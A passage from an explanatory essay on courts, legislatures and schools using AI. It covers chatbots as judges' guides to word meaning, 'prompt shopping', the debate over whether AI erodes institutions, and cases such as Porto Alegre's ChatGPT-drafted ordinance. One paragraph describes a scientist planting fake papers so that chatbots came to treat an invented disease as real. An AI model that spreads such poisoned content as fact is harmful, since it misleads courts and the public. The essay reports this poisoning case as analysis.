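The figure of nine makes the better models look worse than they were. In one wording, the model has to say whether it *disagrees* that someone is *not* covered, which would confuse many people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, reached the same judgment under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the stories. Still, a lawyer could try different wordings until one works, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". Newsom's remedy of publishing the question wouldn't expose this unless lawyers also had to publish the versions they discarded.

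The researchers also had judgments on the same stories from more than 1,300 American native English speakers, about 30 for each story. GPT-4 matched the human majority 83% of the time when the researchers used the wording that worked best and set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" using the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time.

GPT-4 disagreed with most people in one case about Belinda, a sculptor whose home insurance covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source, such as a burst pipe". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

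These results apply to older models. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the initial stage because Newsom's argument depends on the huge amount of text used in that stage. Current systems probably give more consistent answers. Ronald Sandgrund, who wrote the *Colorado Lawyer* article, had for years asked chatbots about an obscure game called Wilderness Frisbee and received a different and increasingly invented account each time. In June 2026, three leading models all described it accurately.

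More consistent answers would remove one objection to courts using AI, but if a model is consistently wrong about what people think, every court that consults it will make the same mistake. Consistent answers may also hide real disagreement. Colorado courts usually resolve an ambiguous insurance term in favour of the policyholder. If ordinary speakers disagree about what a term means but a chatbot gives one confident definition, a judge may see no ambiguity, and the policyholder could lose a case they should have won.

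### Whose usage does the answer describe?

Newsom assumes that a model's answers reflect how people use a word. Purushothama and colleagues think it more likely that the answers imitate what people have written *about* words in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions. If so, a judge who checks a dictionary against ChatGPT may get an answer that is itself based on dictionaries.

Newsom also saw little reason to worry that anyone could distort the training text, because there is so much of it. This is plausible for a common word like "landscaping" but not for rare terms. Sandgrund cites a scientist who invented a disease called bixonimania and put two fake papers about it online. Chatbots began to treat the disease as real, and peer-reviewed articles later cited the fake papers.

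Ordinary use of AI could have a larger effect than deliberate tampering. About a quarter of public webpages now contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, so a model trained on the recent web is trained partly on other models' output. If a court used such a model to find out how ordinary people use a word, the answer would mix human usage with that of earlier chatbots, and the ruling could make that mixture binding. Courts could reduce this problem by using collections of text from before 2022, though these would become less useful over time for interpreting words in new contracts.

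Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. The evidence supports them when the task is deciding what a word means. A chatbot can suggest possible senses of a word, which a judge can check against other evidence. It is much less suited to deciding which sense most people share.

### The case that AI destroys institutions

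Courts could use AI well for definitions and still be harmed by using it for everything else. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", meaning the rule of law, universities and the press. They define an institution by the norms and values shared by people in a field, so they distinguish the law from any particular court building or staff. They argue that AI wears down expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from one another.

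Suppose a busy county court buys a system that summarizes every file and drafts a ruling for the judge.

Courts that rely on AI lose expertise first. New clerks used to learn by reading whole files and defending their drafts to a judge who knew more than they did. Now they check AI summaries. Fifteen years later, some of them are judges who can't easily tell when a summary has left out the fact that mattered.

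When AI drafts decisions, people lose some of their chances to stop and think. A judge who has to write out the reasons for evicting a tenant may find while writing that they don't hold up. If AI writes the reasons, the judge may never discover this, and a clerk who would have objected has less opportunity to do so.

People become **isolated** as they deal more with AI systems and less with each other. A clerk asks the AI instead of a colleague, and a tenant gets an automated explanation instead of a hearing. Hartzog and Silbey fear that people who lose the habit of dealing with one another will stop respecting the roles and rules that institutions need.

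Good drafts can cause this harm too. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026), Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI mostly does this damage while working as intended. A more accurate system might even make things worse, because the court would have less reason to keep people who can do the work without it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment is similar, but Hartzog and Silbey put more weight on interactions between people inside the institution.

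The published opinions on word meaning don't fit this story well. Newsom spent many hours on the meaning of "landscaping" before he asked ChatGPT. He also discussed it with his clerk, printed the results and invited people to disagree. The judges in *Ross* argued about ChatGPT in three separate opinions. In these cases AI gave judges something more to reason about. But they were appeals judges with clerks and time, and they chose to disclose what they did, so an overloaded county court would be a much better test.

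### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces his summary. He thinks their unstated baseline is institutions as they ought to work, with courts that hold everyone to account and universities devoted to free inquiry. Actual institutions often fall well short. For a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, for example, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all.

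Perlman's point is the same one that makes a counterfactual baseline necessary in studies of language. If the county court was already giving each eviction four minutes, its judges had little time for reflection that AI could take away. The objection doesn't show that AI would improve such a court, and help for one tenant is compatible with slow damage to the training of clerks. (Perlman disclosed that Claude had been "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text" of his reply, though the ideas were nearly all his own.)

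The law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, is more sympathetic to Hartzog and Silbey because they treat institutions as doing more than producing rulings or graduates. But he thinks AI is speeding up a decline that had already begun, since people were losing their commitment to institutional roles and rules well before chatbots. His example is *The New York Times* in 2020, when reporters demanded a say over the opinion pages, traditionally a separate department, and the publisher gave way. If he is right, removing AI would slow the decline without stopping it.

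He also suggests that the two sides disagree partly about how to act under uncertainty. Perlman wants to weigh the harms and benefits of each application. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as saying that the possible loss is so large and permanent that society should take precautions without waiting for conclusive evidence. Yet the remedies they offer are fairly modest. In *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss this mismatch and the case for tools built for a particular institution instead of general-purpose ones. If such tools would be safe, the damage depends on design choices that people can change, which is close to what Perlman means when he calls the effects contingent.

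Most of this dispute rests on argument, and neither side has compared courts that adopted AI with similar courts that didn't. The claim about expertise would be the easiest to test, because researchers could give clerks from both kinds of court the same files, without AI, and see who spots a planted error. Professional Go gives some reason to doubt that skill must decline, since players improved after they began studying with AI. But they still have to play matches without it. Whether a court also requires its clerks to work unaided at times may matter more than which system it buys.

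The claim about short-circuited decisions has slightly more evidence behind it, because AI-generated peer reviews at a leading conference gave less weight to clarity and importance than other reviews did. The claim about isolation is the hardest to assess, since people were spending less time together for many other reasons. "Death sentence" is a forecast, and nothing yet observed in courts comes close to supporting it.

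### Machine text in law and machines in office

Institutions have ways of stopping bad AI-generated text before it takes effect. In 2024, a Colorado appeals court considered how to punish a man without a lawyer whose AI-assisted brief cited eight cases that didn't exist. The court searched for the cases and couldn't find them, so they never became part of the law. This check works because a cited case either exists or doesn't, but nobody has a reason to stop a clause that is only slightly different from what a human would have written.

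An ordinance drafted by ChatGPT became law in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of about 1.3 million people, the Associated Press reported in November 2023. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT to write a proposal that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He submitted it without telling his colleagues where it came from, and they passed it unanimously. Rosário revealed its origin only afterwards, and said the council wouldn't even have voted on it if he had told them earlier.

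Rosário chose the aim, and the text is law because the councillors voted for it, so ChatGPT held no power here. The councillors could have amended the text, and they can still repeal it. But they didn't know that ChatGPT had written it, so they couldn't take that into account, and the ordinance will look like any other to anyone who later copies it. This is a very quick form of provenance laundering, in which a public vote took the place of years of gradual reuse. The case is only one ordinance on a minor subject, and it shows that machine wording can pass through a legislature unnoticed, but not that the wording changed what the councillors wanted.

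In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet responsible for public procurement, and said it would make government contracts free of corruption. However, the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he held the office's legal power.

The arrangement could still affect real decisions. If officials routinely award contracts to whichever bidder the system ranks highest, its ranking decides who gets the money, regardless of who is responsible under the decree. A losing bidder would then need to know how the system ranked the bids and who could overrule it, neither of which is clear from the title. An ordinary scoring tool in a local benefits office could have more authority than Diella if its score settles claims and nobody there feels able to depart from it.

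### Schools that said no

Institutions can also resist AI. Education Week reported in September 2026 that the two largest school districts in the United States had announced limits on students' use of generative AI (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers students of all ages.

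These decisions are evidence that institutions can do more than adapt to AI. STOC's committee, which allowed AI, only had to check whether authors understood their finished papers. A school has to worry about whether a ten-year-old will learn to write at all, so it can reasonably want students to practice for some years without AI before they use it. In this respect, limits on AI in schools address Hartzog and Silbey's concern about expertise better than most of the proposals for courts.

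AI can still influence a school that bans pupils from using it. Pupils can use a chatbot at home, and a rule for pupils doesn't in itself stop a teacher from drafting a rubric with one. A criterion the chatbot suggested, such as "considers multiple perspectives", could then become the standard for a good essay even if no pupil ever uses AI in class. A district that wanted to prevent this would have to check its own documents as well as its pupils' homework.

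Researchers may benefit most from schools' limits on AI, because they can compare pupils under different rules. New York's ban treats younger and older pupils in the same city differently, and other large districts have made different choices. If pupils' essays grow more alike in districts that allow AI but not in those that restrict it, that would be better evidence that AI is the cause than a national trend would be. Pupils can still use AI at home, however, so a small difference would be hard to interpret.

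### Would people accept AI in authority?

An AI system could hold an office in practice only if enough people treated its decisions as binding. In 2021, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries a related question, whether they would support reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI system with access to their data. Among the Europeans surveyed, 51% were in favour.

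Support for the idea varied widely by country. It was 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, while 69% of people in the United Kingdom were opposed. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60% of Americans opposed it.

These answers are weak evidence that people would obey an AI legislator. The question combined fewer politicians with more AI, so someone who dislikes politicians could say yes for that reason alone. It also left out who would build the system, whether voters could remove it, and what would happen when it made a mistake. Most respondents had probably never used a capable chatbot, since the survey came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Their answers might be different now if they have seen a chatbot invent a court case or have come to rely on one every day.

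The survey also asked people only what they would support, not what they thought others would accept. A better survey would describe a specific decision, such as a refused benefit claim, and vary whether it was made by a person, an AI system or a person using AI. It would then ask respondents whether they would comply, whether they would appeal, and what they thought most other people would do.
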